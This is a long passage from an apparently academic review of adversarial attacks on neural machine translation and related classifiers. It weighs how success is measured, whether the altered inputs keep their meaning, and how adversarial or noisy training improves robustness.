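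Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often Seq2Sick uses the easier method of adding an English equivalent of the chosen word to the input. On an English-to-Chinese transformer, the attack made the chosen word appear in the translation for 59% of sentences. In 44% of those successes, it had added an English equivalent, identified using a bilingual dictionary. Without these cases, the success rate is about 33%. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report no such check for "guerre", so some of their successes may come from adding words about war to the English sentence.

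Wu and colleagues propose a stricter task. The attack must remove the translation of a chosen source word without changing that word, and the output must contain none of the translations listed in the dictionary. Their method adjusts probabilities with a Gumbel-softmax relaxation and uses a forward and a backward language model to keep the text fluent. It succeeded on 73% of examples against the transformer, compared with 47% for Seq2Sick with its loss reversed to suit the task. The rule prevents the attack from succeeding by simply replacing the chosen word, but edits elsewhere can still change that word's meaning, and the dictionary may omit a correct translation.

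### Sampling instead of projection

The relaxed attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues samples sentences from optimised probabilities instead of projecting. It was more than three times as fast as TransFool on Marian. Its English-to-French success rates were two to five points higher, at 72% on Marian and 65% on mBART50, but the two papers used different test sentences, so the difference is weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

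The relaxed attack also changed the similarity term. TransFool's linear layer gives a token the same vector in every sentence, whereas the relaxed attack uses vectors from inside the language model, which depend on the surrounding words. It gives rare tokens more weight because they tend to carry more of the meaning. Similarity on Marian was again 0.85, but perplexity was 229, compared with TransFool's 182, possibly because the relaxed attack has no separate fluency term.

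Both attacks are limited by their language model. On passages from books, the relaxed attack's similarity fell to 0.79 and its perplexity rose to 377. Sadrizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the language model's training on Wikipedia, which is a poor match for literary text.

### Changing what kind of text the translation is

A translation with a low BLEU score may still convey the original's overall message. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, instead try to change the translation's class, for example from a positive film review to a negative one. Their attack, ACT, has no access to gradients. It estimates the importance of each input word by deleting it, then tries replacements and translates the results. An attack is complete only when the wrong class has a clear lead in a classifier's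 logits and the BLEU score between the old and new translations is below 0.4. The second condition is meant to ensure that the attack changes the translation and does not merely fool the classifier.

For English-to-French translations of film reviews, ACT changed the sentiment class in 40% of cases, as judged by a separate classifier, compared with 10% for TransFool and 2% for an adapted Seq2Sick. Neither of the other two attacks was designed to change the class, so the gap mainly shows that a large fall in BLEU often doesn't change the sentiment. In one successful ACT attack, "entertaining" was replaced with "goofy" in "a solidly entertaining little film", and Marian's translation described the film as "complètement dégueulasse" (completely disgusting). "Goofy" is less flattering than "entertaining", but the translation is plainly wrong.

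Some other successes may be correct translations of reviews whose sentiment has changed. An English classifier gave only 72% of the altered reviews the same class as the originals. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues required the English class to stay the same, ACT's success rate fell from 40% to 34%. Most of the effect therefore remains under the stricter rule, if the English classifier is accurate.

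The human check is harder to interpret. Volunteers labelled the sentiment of 80 French translations from successful attacks, and the paper reports that they agreed with "the ground-truth labels (in the dataset)" 71.3% of the time. Taken literally, this would mean most translations kept their original sentiment and the attack mainly fooled the classifier. The paper concludes the opposite, which makes sense only if 71.3% measures agreement with the classifier's new labels.

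### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Commercial translation services do not reveal their gradients, and sending them many queries costs money. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, therefore build a stand-in for the system they attack. They collect its outputs for 50 texts, sort the text-output pairs into three clusters, and train a small classifier to predict the cluster. To attack a text, they find the cluster least like it and replace words with synonyms that push the classifier towards that cluster. They stop when the predicted cluster changes or the similarity to the original text falls to 0.94.

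With five candidate texts per input, the attack cut BLEU for Google's English-to-French translations by 27%, compared with 21% for TransFool. On Alibaba's service the figures were 49% and 24%. The attack cut BLEU for Alibaba's English-to-Chinese translations by 64%, which the abstract wrongly describes as a gain over earlier results of "up to 0.64 RDBLEU". Another attack, PROTES, also reached 64% there, and it did better on Baidu's English-to-Chinese service, with 68% against 60%. But PROTES changed the texts much more. Their similarity to the originals was about 0.67 in both cases, compared with 0.86 to 0.87 for the other attack.

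The search by Wang and colleagues does not measure translation quality. It finds words that affect the cluster, but the method gives no reason to expect these words to be hard to translate. Some of the fall in BLEU may come from correct translations of the synonyms, which can differ from the reference translation. The similarity limit is also looser than it seems, because the attack may keep the text that crosses it.

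Two projects at ETH Zurich in 2026 aim to build harder test sets without comparing the translation of a changed sentence with the reference for the original. They score translations with neural networks that take only the source and the translation as input, so a correct translation of a changed word does not lower the score.

In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) returned to gradients, but used them to score token swaps instead of using projection. Their loss combines a grammar classifier with Sentinel, a network that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps for about 50 texts, scores a sample of the resulting candidates with the full loss, and keeps the best plus a few random ones. The stronger version then runs a second search to make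 the text more predictable to another language model.

This version lowered the average quality score from 0.93 to 0.82 across five languages and three translation models. Asking a language model for difficult texts gave a score of 0.86. But the attack isn't designed to preserve meaning. For example, it changed a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report to "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." A bad translation of the new sentence is still a failure, but it doesn't show that a small change to the original would have caused one.

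In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite source texts. The model writes several versions of each text, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score rewards lower estimated translation quality, correct grammar and similar length. It also includes a loose similarity test with a threshold of 0.70. An earlier score that kept rising with similarity had encouraged the model to make only minimal edits. On texts from the 2025 WMT translation competition, estimated translation quality for Italian fell from 0.63 to 0.48. It was 0.64 when the same model had only instructions to make the text harder and none of this training.

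Both projects show why the choice of loss matters. When Zogaj and colleagues rewarded their model for lowering Sentinel's predictions, it produced long, complicated sentences that Sentinel rated as harder, but the measured translation quality rose slightly, to 0.66. Kalikman and colleagues also used Sentinel and did get worse translations, so the outcome depends on the search as well as the estimator. Even the better reward failed if training went on too long. After 3,500 steps, the rewriting model was producing repetitive text, and "high high" appeared 1,965 times in its output.

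Attacks on speech translation avoid the obstacle that all these text attacks have to work around, because sound is continuous. An attacker can add a small gradient step to a recording and still have a valid recording, without projecting the result onto a vocabulary. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, feed the decoder the words of a chosen sentence and adjust the audio until the model is likely to produce each next word. Their target is a complete sentence, such as "Are you insane?", whereas the text attacks usually aim only for one keyword or any bad translation. They also optimise the input to a music generator so that a translation system outputs the chosen sentence when given what people take for ordinary music.

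## Do the altered sentences still mean the same?

The altered sentences often change in meaning, and then a different translation may be correct. Michel and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 against earlier attacks on seq2seq models, including *Seq2Sick*. Under their rule, an attack must keep the meaning of the input while the output loses its meaning. This rule is hard to apply because someone has to judge the meaning of every altered sentence, and the quicker substitutes for that judgement all fail in some cases.

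### Damage on both sides

Michel and colleagues' success score, introduced earlier, has a simple formula. Let $s$ be the chrF similarity between two texts, $x$ and $\hat{x}$ the original and altered inputs, $y$ the reference translation, and $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ the model's translations of the two inputs. Then

$$S = s(x,\hat{x}) + \frac{s(y,y_M) - s(y,\hat{y}_M)}{s(y,y_M)}$$

The fraction is zero if the new translation is closer to the reference than the old one. An attack succeeds if its score is above 1, which means that the output has lost a larger share of its similarity than the input has.

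Michel and colleagues tested the score on attacks that use the gradient to choose up to three word replacements per sentence. One version could use any word in the vocabulary, and another only the ten nearest neighbours of the original word. The third misspelled words, usually by swapping two adjacent letters. The table gives averages for a word-based LSTM that translated French into English, and shows what each version did to "pourquoi" (why).

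| Permitted change | "Pourquoi" became | Input similarity | Relative loss in output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | "construisant" (building) | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Near neighbours | "interrogez" (interrogate) | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Swapped letters | "Puorquoi" | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unrestricted attack did the most damage to the output. When the score also counted how well the input kept its meaning, letter swaps ranked first, and they were the only version to average above 1 for every model and language pair in the study. Restricting replacements to near neighbours ranked last on this combined score. It did less damage to the output and did not reliably preserve the input's meaning, since near neighbours such as "interrogez" and "pourquoi" are not always synonyms.

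A flawless translator would also get a total of about 1. If an attack replaces a quarter of a sentence with unrelated words, the input similarity is about 0.75. A correct translation of the new sentence would then lose about a quarter of its matches with the old reference, which brings the total to 1. So the unrestricted attack's 0.999 gives little reason to think the model translated the altered sentences any worse than the originals. Some translations could still have failed badly despite this average, and chrF may not fall at the same rate in French and English.

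The letter swaps' higher score depends partly on the measure. chrF compares letter sequences, and "Puorquoi" shares most of its sequences with "Pourquoi". On METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems, the near-neighbour inputs scored closer to the originals in Czech and German, though not in French. Misspellings also easily disrupt a word-based model, because it treats every unfamiliar word as the same "unknown" token. When the LSTM could split words into smaller pieces, the relative loss in French-to-English translation was 0.198 instead of 0.236. The total was still 1.077, so the word-based vocabulary explains only part of the damage.

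The score can also miss a real fault. The LSTM translated "C'était en Juillet 1969" as "This was in July 1969". After the attack changed the input to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which a French reader could easily understand, the model wrote "This is. in 1969" and dropped the month. The measured loss was zero, probably because "This is" matched the reference, "This is from July, 1969", and offset the lost month. Two misspellings in such a short sentence also cut the input similarity to 0.54, so the attack counted as a clear failure.

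### Similarity scores and human ratings

Michel and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the meanings of two sentences were, from 0 (completely different, or a meaningless sentence) to 5 (essentially the same, with both sentences well formed). The raters compared 900 altered French inputs with the originals, and 1,200 English translations with the reference translations. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The table shows how closely each automatic score correlated with the ratings.

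| Texts | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French inputs | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF did best, although its lead over METEOR in English was too small to be statistically reliable. Even in French, a correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. The correlation was weakest, at 0.383, for letter swaps, the attack that chrF favours most.

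Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF above 0.78, so a lower score is a useful warning that the meaning may have changed. The average scores for the unrestricted and near-neighbour attacks on the French LSTM are below 0.78. A pair can also score above 0.78 and differ in meaning. For example, replacing "helps" with "arrests" in the nine-word policeman sentence gives a chrF of about 0.85. The number of such pairs can't be worked out from the 90% figure.

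### Dogs and cops in *Seq2Sick*'s inputs

One *Seq2Sick* attack on English-to-German translation aimed to make the output include "Hund" (dog) and "sitzt" (sits). It changed the caption "A toddler is cooking with another person" to "A dog is sit with another UNK", where UNK stands for a word outside the vocabulary. The attack replaced three of the seven words, and two of the replacements, "dog" and "sit", were English for the target words. The model's output, "Ein Hund sitzt mit einem anderen UNK", is a correct translation of the altered sentence.

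A news example is less clear-cut. The text reported that Boris Yeltsin had stayed home "nursing a respiratory infection", and the target words were "police" and "arrest". The attack replaced "nursing a" with "cops cops", and the headline changed from "yeltsin stays home after illness" to "yeltsin stays home after police arrest". The altered text doesn't mean the same as the original, and "police" is a fair rendering of "cops", but the headline still contains a serious error because the text doesn't mention an arrest.

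Cheng and colleagues checked the altered texts in two ways. In one, a sentiment classifier gave a different label to only 11 of 500 news texts (2.2%) after the attack, which they took as evidence that the texts had kept their meaning. But texts with the same sentiment can describe different events, such as a toddler cooking and a dog sitting. The news texts also averaged about 35 words, most of which the attack left unchanged, so random replacements might have preserved the overall sentiment just as well. A fair test would compare how often the label changes after the attack with how often it changes after random replacements.

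The other check, perplexity, counts against the attack. Average perplexity rose from 102 to 352 when the attack aimed for two keywords, so each word was about three and a half times as hard for a language model to predict. This suggests that many of the altered texts no longer read like ordinary news, as in "Cops cops respiratory infection".

### From Oregon to Quebec

*TransFool* produces more natural sentences, but they can still differ in meaning from the originals. One original sentence begins "The most eager is Oregon, which is enlisting 5,000 drivers" and refers to the country's biggest experiment. The attack replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec", and Marian's French translation then meant roughly "Quebec, which is part of the country's biggest experiment, has 5,000 drivers."

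Sadrizadeh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change in this translation. The new name is a direct and correct result of the edit, while the missing phrase "The most eager is" is the model's mistake. The success criterion doesn't separate them because it compares the translation with a reference that still mentions Oregon.

To see how much each change matters, we can change only the name in the model's original translation, which gives an acceptable translation of the altered sentence. The scores below use the usual smoothing, which keeps BLEU above zero when two texts share no four-word sequence.

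| French text | BLEU against the old reference |
|---|---|
| Model's translation of the original sentence | 0.21 |
| The same translation with "le Québec" instead of "l'Oregon" | 0.12 |
| Model's translation of the altered sentence | 0.07 |

About two-thirds of the fall in score would have happened even if the model had made no new mistake, because changing the name breaks the only four-token sequence that the original translation shared with the reference, "est l'Oregon, qui" (the comma counts as a token). The error-free version keeps 57% of the original score, just above the 50% threshold below which an attack counts as successful.

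This example is invalid under Michel and colleagues' rule because the old reference is wrong for the new sentence. Yet dropping "The most eager is" is a real fault. Sadrizadeh and colleagues defend such edits by a different standard, under which changing a patient's name in a medical text should not make the rest of the translation worse. This standard is reasonable, but applying it requires a way to score the new translation without the old reference.

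They tried this by translating the French back into English. On BLEURT-20, the neural similarity measure, the original sentences had an average similarity of 0.81 to their back-translations, and the altered sentences 0.73. This fall of about 10% is evidence of real damage, but it is much smaller than the 56% fall against the old references (from 0.73 to 0.32) in a separate run that also used BLEURT-20 to decide success. The two figures compare different texts in different languages, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how much of the loss was legitimate, but it suggests that the old references greatly exaggerate the damage.

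### Translating there and back

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, had earlier made round-trip translation the test of success itself. If $r(x)$ is the sentence that comes back after a round trip and $s$ is now BLEU, the test measures

$$d = \frac{s(x, r(x)) - s(\hat{x}, r(\hat{x}))}{s(x, r(x))}$$

An attack succeeds if $d$ exceeds a chosen threshold. It can succeed even if it changes the input's meaning, because the test compares each sentence only with its own back-translation. The dog caption should fail this test, since a competent translator would turn "Ein Hund sitzt" back into a sentence about a sitting dog.

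BLEU can still penalise a correct translation. Suppose the altered sentence begins "policeman nabs protesters", the German has "verhaftet", and the back-translation has "arrests" instead of "nabs". That one changed word lowers BLEU to 0.75. If the back-translation of the original sentence matched it perfectly, $d$ is 0.25. The test can also miss mistakes. In the earlier example, where a model copied "working Players" into German as if it were a name, a second model might copy the phrase back into English and give a perfect match.

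Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* that the system that translates back may also be at fault. In their example, an attack replaces the Chinese word for "huge" with the word for "light". The English translation is good, but the translation back into Chinese is poor. They therefore add a round trip that starts from the English translation, and reject the example if that trip loses too much similarity. This removed about 10% of the examples on English-to-French translation.

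The extra trip uses the attacked model on the way back, so it can also discard real failures, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge. The threshold for $d$ matters at least as much. They required a loss of more than 50% for English-to-German and English-to-French translation, but only 1% for Chinese-to-English. The harmless change from "nabs" to "arrests" would easily pass a 1% threshold.

### What readers thought of the altered texts

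Sadrizadeh and colleagues also ran a human evaluation with 90 English sentences. Two volunteers rated each sentence from 0 to 100, and the researchers excluded sentences on which the two ratings differed by 30 points or more. *TransFool*'s altered sentences averaged 66.4 for fluency and 67.8 for similarity to the originals. The volunteers' instructions described that level of similarity as roughly equivalent, though some details may differ. Both averages were higher than those for *Seq2Sick* and the nearest-neighbour attack.

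In a further survey, volunteers saw an altered English sentence with either the French reference for the original sentence or the model's new translation, and rated how well the French translated the English. For successful attacks, the references received higher ratings on average, even though they were written for the unaltered sentences. This is better evidence of real errors than a fall in BLEU. But people may also prefer the references to the model's translations of unaltered sentences, and a fair comparison would subtract that difference.

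To rate similarity, volunteers said how much they agreed with the statement "The sentence is similar to the reference text." Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, warn against this kind of question, because readers may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4.

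The texts came from two classifier attacks described as replacing words with synonyms. Their average scores were 3.28 and 2.70. One attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's verdict on the film changed from positive to negative, which is reasonable given the new wording. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), another evaluation of attacks on classifiers, likewise found that the altered texts were often unnatural and often no longer fitted their original labels.

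Morris and colleagues then tightened one attack's similarity limits to match human judgement and added a grammar check, which cut the attack's success rate from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the remaining cases are convincing. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped a classifier's answer from negative to positive. The limits also affected which attack looked stronger. The attack with the higher published success rate had looser limits, and its search method did worse than the other's under the same limits.

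These numbers may not apply to translation, where the attacks and outputs differ. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues applied similar filters to *TransFool*, its success rate also fell as the limits became stricter, but remained higher than those of *Seq2Sick* and the nearest-neighbour attack throughout.

### Looking for the keyword's meaning in the input

Keyword attacks allow a narrower test that doesn't require deciding whether the whole sentence has kept its meaning. If nothing in the altered input means "war", then "guerre" in the French translation is an error. By this test, "Hund" and "sitzt" are not errors in the dog caption. In the Yeltsin headline, "arrest" is an error, but "police" is not.

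The dictionary check by Wu and colleagues works this way, and *Seq2Sick* succeeded about 33% of the time under it. These successes are unlikely to be luck, because randomly replacing 30% of the input tokens never produced the chosen keyword.

Random replacement did much better at removing a word from the translation. Wu and colleagues counted a removal as invalid if the attack had also deleted every English equivalent of the word from the input. The last column below excludes these invalid removals.

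| Attack | Word removed | Share of these that are invalid | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of 30% of tokens | 53.9% | 64.1% | 19% |
| Gradient-based token swaps | 45.6% | 67.7% | 15% |
| Synonym replacement, with positions ranked by gradient | 84.6% | 60.8% | 33% |

After the correction, the gradient-based swaps did slightly worse than random replacement. But in a later test by Wu and colleagues, the swaps altered only about 7% of the sentence, compared with 32% for random replacement. However, most of the successes of all three attacks came from deleting the word whose translation was supposed to disappear.

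A dictionary can miss an unusual synonym, or list a word as a synonym when it has a different meaning in the sentence. Context can also justify a keyword that has no equivalent in the input. For example, if a text describes a man leaving in handcuffs with two officers, a summary may reasonably mention an arrest.

The test also needs an input that people can understand. Wu and colleagues asked people to rate altered sentences from attacks that had to leave the chosen source word in place. The raters judged 21% of *Seq2Sick*'s sentences meaningful, 63% mediocre and 16% meaningless, compared with 34%, 60% and 6% for Wu and colleagues' own attack. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran their adapted *Seq2Sick* on the Oregon sentence, it changed "eager" to "buzz", "Oregon" to "FREE" and "biggest experiment" to "great developer". Marian translated the result almost word for word, and it is hard to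 say what a better French translation would be.

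## How can a weak model be told apart from a narrow training set?

When an attack causes an error, the model may be unable to handle inputs of that kind, or its training data may have contained too few of them. One way to find out is to train the model on some attacked inputs and test it again. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) turned this into a procedure for models that classify sentences or answer questions. The procedure does not apply directly to gradient attacks on translation models. The closest evidence for those attacks comes from experiments meant to make models more robust.

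### A small dose of the attack

The procedure starts with a model that does well on its original test set and much worse on a challenge set, a collection of altered inputs. Researchers fine-tune the model on a few challenge examples, which means that they continue its training on them. They then measure its accuracy on both test sets again, with three possible outcomes:

| Challenge set | Original test set | What this suggests |
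|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises to about the original level | Accuracy stays high | The original training data lacked variety |
| Accuracy stays low | Accuracy stays high | The model can't adapt to such inputs |
| Accuracy rises or stays low | Accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one contains an accidental pattern |

A gap that closes suggests a weakness in the dataset, while one that stays open suggests a weakness in the model. Liu and colleagues note that a failure can have both causes.

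Most of the challenge sets concern natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. The "word overlap" set adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis. The "negation" set adds "and false is not true", and the word "not" tends to make models answer "contradiction". Neither addition changes the right answer. For ESIM, a model built on LSTMs, training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training set, closed more than 90% of the gap on both sets. Accuracy on the original task stayed high, so the model was clearly able to ignore the added words.

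Spelling errors were much harder to fix. Fine-tuning closed little of the gap, even for a version of ESIM that also read each word letter by letter, and left accuracy on the original task unchanged. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weakness goes beyond the way the model represents words. But they used at most 1,000 challenge examples, so they could not tell a model that needs 100,000 misspelled sentences from one that can never learn to read them.

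On numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed ESIM's entire gap, but accuracy on the original task fell substantially. It seems unlikely that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and Liu and colleagues found an easier explanation. Three rules that never compare any numbers give the right answer for 82% of the 7,596 examples:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
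2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral".
3. If only the premise does, answer "entailment".

The second rule alone is right for 2,532 of the 2,664 examples it covers. A model that learns such rules will do well on the challenge set but make mistakes on ordinary sentences containing "more than". Liu and colleagues infer that a challenge set with this outcome probably tests one narrow aspect of a skill.

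A fall in accuracy on the original test set can also count against the original dataset. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tested a model that judges claims about tables. They edited claims so that the right answer changed, for example by saying that an album came out at the start of 1979 instead of the end. Fine-tuning on 100 edited claims raised accuracy on claims edited this way from 51% to 58%, but lowered accuracy on the standard test set from 75% to 67%. They suspect that the model had relied on accidental patterns in the original data that didn't hold for the edited claims. The fall in original accuracy shows that the datasets conflict, but someone has to inspect both to find out which one is misleading.

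Liu and colleagues note another limit of the method, which is that a model can learn to give the same answer every time if nearly all the challenge examples share that answer. They therefore left out a set of examples with antonyms, for which the right answer was always "contradiction". Neither study reports a control in which the model trains on the same number of unaltered examples, so some of the lost accuracy could come from the extra training.

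### An attack that can start again

These challenge sets test every model on the same words. A gradient attack computes its edits from the model's parameters, so fine-tuning the model can change the edits. Suppose an attack replaces "helps" with "assists" in the policeman sentence, and the model writes "verhaftet" (arrests). After training on many such examples, the model may translate "assists" correctly, which closes the gap on the stored sentences, but a new attack on the retrained model might succeed with "aids".

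A fixed challenge set doesn't use gradients, but it can still make a model look more robust than it is. One of Liu and colleagues' challenge sets tests reading comprehension by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. Fine-tuning on 400 examples closed more than 60% of one model's gap, and Liu and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to discount the last sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) tested this in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* by shuffling the sentences in each passage. Fine-tuning on 700 random examples raised their model's score by 10.3 points with the misleading sentence at the end, but only 4.9 points after shuffling. They seem to have included the fine-tuning examples in the test, which would inflate both gains, but the difference still suggests that much of the improvement depended on the sentence's position.

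Training on one pattern may also do little to help a model with another. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) describes an earlier study in which almost nothing that models learned from one template for altering sentences helped with the others. A second study had mixed results. Chien and Kalita add that nobody can devise and train on every possible kind of altered sentence.

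A retrained model has to be tested against a new attack, preferably several kinds. If a single attack fails, the model may have become more robust, or its loss may have become harder to search with gradients.

For translation, the training examples also need correct outputs. *Seq2Sick* changed a caption about a toddler cooking into one about a dog sitting, which made the original German translation wrong. Fine-tuning on the new caption with the old translation would teach the model a mistake. The test is only valid if the edits preserve meaning or every altered sentence is translated again.

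Adversarial training of translation models is the nearest available substitute. When it succeeds, it shows that the same network can learn to handle altered sentences if the training data include them, which is what defines a dataset weakness. It doesn't show that a small number of altered sentences would be enough, because they are usually mixed in throughout training.

### Training on typos, testing on scrambled words

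In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained the same character-based network on several kinds of noisy text. They scrambled the letters of every word, replaced one letter per word with a neighbour on the keyboard, or inserted human errors from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history. The table gives BLEU scores for French-to-English translation.

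| Training text | Clean | Scrambled words | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled words | 39.5 | **39.7** | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | **38.9** | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | **36.0** |
| All three | 37.0 | **36.6** | **35.3** | **31.8** |

Training on one kind of noise nearly removed the damage from that kind but barely helped with the others. Training on a mix of all three gave good scores on each but lowered the score on clean text by 5.5 points. The network could learn to read every kind of noise, which suggests that the weakness was in the dataset. The results also suggest that more data might have fixed the failures on spelling errors in the inoculation test, although the task and the models were different.

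Belinkov and Bisk did not run a gradient attack on the retrained models. Their test on human errors may also be too easy, because the training and test errors came from the same lists. The German list was enough to replace 40% of the words in the test set, but it contained only about 3,400 misspellings of 1,344 words, few enough that a model could largely memorise them.

The experiments also show that either a different design or different training data can prevent the same failure. Belinkov and Bisk built a second model that represents each word by the average of its letters' embeddings, so the order of the letters makes no difference. Without any noisy training data, it scored 34.3 on both clean and scrambled French. The original network learned to do something similar when it was trained on scrambled words. Its filters, which combine six neighbouring characters, gave them nearly equal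 weights. Blaming only the design or only the data is therefore partly a matter of convention.

It is less clear whether artificial noise prepares a model for real mistakes. None of Belinkov and Bisk's models trained only on artificial noise did well on human errors. In a small sample, about a third of the German errors were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", which scrambling and keyboard typos don't imitate. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports better results with a different mixture of artificial errors. Training on this mixture recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to human errors and changed scores on clean text by less than one point. But it had no significant effect on MTNT, another fixed test set of noisy text.

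### Training against the gradient

Ebrahimi and colleagues did run a gradient attack on their retrained character-level models. During training, they edited every word of each sentence once, using the gradient to choose the most damaging flip, insertion, deletion or swap, and trained on both the clean and the attacked text. This took about three times as long as ordinary training. They also trained models on random edits of the same kinds and on Belinkov and Bisk's mixture. The French-to-English BLEU scores were:

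| Training text | Clean | Human errors | Scrambled words | Random edits | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 37.5 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Scrambling, typos and human errors | 34.6 | 30.7 | 34.0 | 12.1 | 7.1* |
| Random edits | 34.5 | 21.6 | 6.8 | 32.6 | 13.6* |
| Clean text and gradient-chosen edits | 37.2 | 23.7 | 7.8 | 32.7 | 31.9 |
| The same plus scrambling and human errors | 37.8 | 30.3 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 |

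Training on gradient-chosen edits raised BLEU under attack from 5.4 to 31.9 and lowered it by only 0.4 points on clean text. This is strong evidence that the original failure came largely from the training data. The model still failed on scrambled words, scoring 7.8, but adding scrambled words to the training text fixed that too.

A fixed test can be misleading. The model trained on Belinkov and Bisk's mixture handled all three kinds of noise it had seen, including completely scrambled words, but its score fell to 12.1 on random flips, insertions, deletions and swaps, which were made without using gradients.

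The scores with asterisks make the other training methods look worse than they are. For those scores, Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the gradient attack to text that already contained the kind of noise used in training. For the scores without asterisks, they attacked clean text. They describe this as the fair comparison, but the models with asterisks were tested on text with two layers of errors.

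Ebrahimi and colleagues also attacked the retrained models with the same quick one-shot method they had used during training. They did not try greedy or beam search, or attacks that remove or replace a particular word. The score of 31.9 is therefore a best case, and a more careful search could lower it.

Every failure in the table shrank when the training text included similar errors. Whether the data is therefore at fault, rather than the model, depends on how much a model should reasonably need from its training data. Belinkov and Bisk point out that people can read scrambled words without practice, but these models needed separate examples of each kind of mistake. A model that needs examples of every new kind of mistake has a weakness in how it generalises, even if each failure on its own counts as a dataset weakness.

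### Which altered sentences are worth training on

The attacks on character-level models mostly produce misspellings, for which the old translation usually remains correct. Michel and colleagues tested what happens when the training examples may change the meaning. They trained a word-based LSTM on the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,\big(-\log p(y \mid x)\big) + \alpha\,\big(-\log p(y \mid \hat{x})\big)$$

where $x$ is the original sentence, $\hat{x}$ the attacked sentence and $y$ the original reference translation. With $\alpha = 1$ the model learns only from attacked sentences, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it learns equally from both. They trained separate models on letter swaps and on unrestricted word replacements. The table gives BLEU on clean French-to-English text and the relative fall in chrF under a letter-swap attack.

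| Training | Clean BLEU | Damage from letter swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.3 | 23.6% |
| Letter swaps, $\alpha = 1$ | 35.3 | 15.7% |
| Letter swaps, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 35.6 | 16.1% |
| Any word, $\alpha = 1$ | 34.0 | 25.7% |
| Any word, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 35.3 | 24.9% |

Training on letter swaps removed a third of the damage without lowering BLEU, and the gains were similar for German and Czech. Training on unrestricted replacements made the model slightly more vulnerable. It also lowered quality on clean text, which Michel and colleagues attribute to false training pairs, in which the reference is no longer a correct translation of the altered sentence. False pairs could also explain why the training gave no protection, but a simpler possible explanation is that the test consisted of misspellings. The unrestricted attack uses only words from the vocabulary, so it gave the models no extra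 training on misspellings.

The attack needs the gradients of the model it targets, so Michel and colleagues presumably ran it again on each retrained model. They report only letter-swap attacks, so their results don't show whether training on unrestricted replacements helps against attacks that use them.

The third of the damage that disappeared is consistent with a weakness in the dataset, but some of the rest probably comes from the model. A word-based network maps every misspelling to the same "unknown" token, so more training examples can improve its predictions from the surrounding words but can't recover the lost letters.

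### Better translations without a new attack

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, replaced whole words and tried to keep the replacements plausible. For each word it attacks, their method uses a language model to find the ten most likely words in that context, then picks the one whose embedding is closest to the direction that increases the loss. It changes up to a quarter of the source words. It also changes up to half of the earlier output words that the decoder reads during training, so that the model learns to continue correctly after a mistake.

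Retraining improved Chinese-to-English translation of clean text by about 2.3 BLEU on average. On the validation set, BLEU rose from 44.6 to 47.0. To test robustness, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey replaced 15% of the words with others that had similar embeddings. The retrained model then scored 39.9 and the ordinary one 35.7, a lead of 4.2 points. The retrained model had already led by 2.4 points on clean text, so the gain in robustness was 1.8 points.

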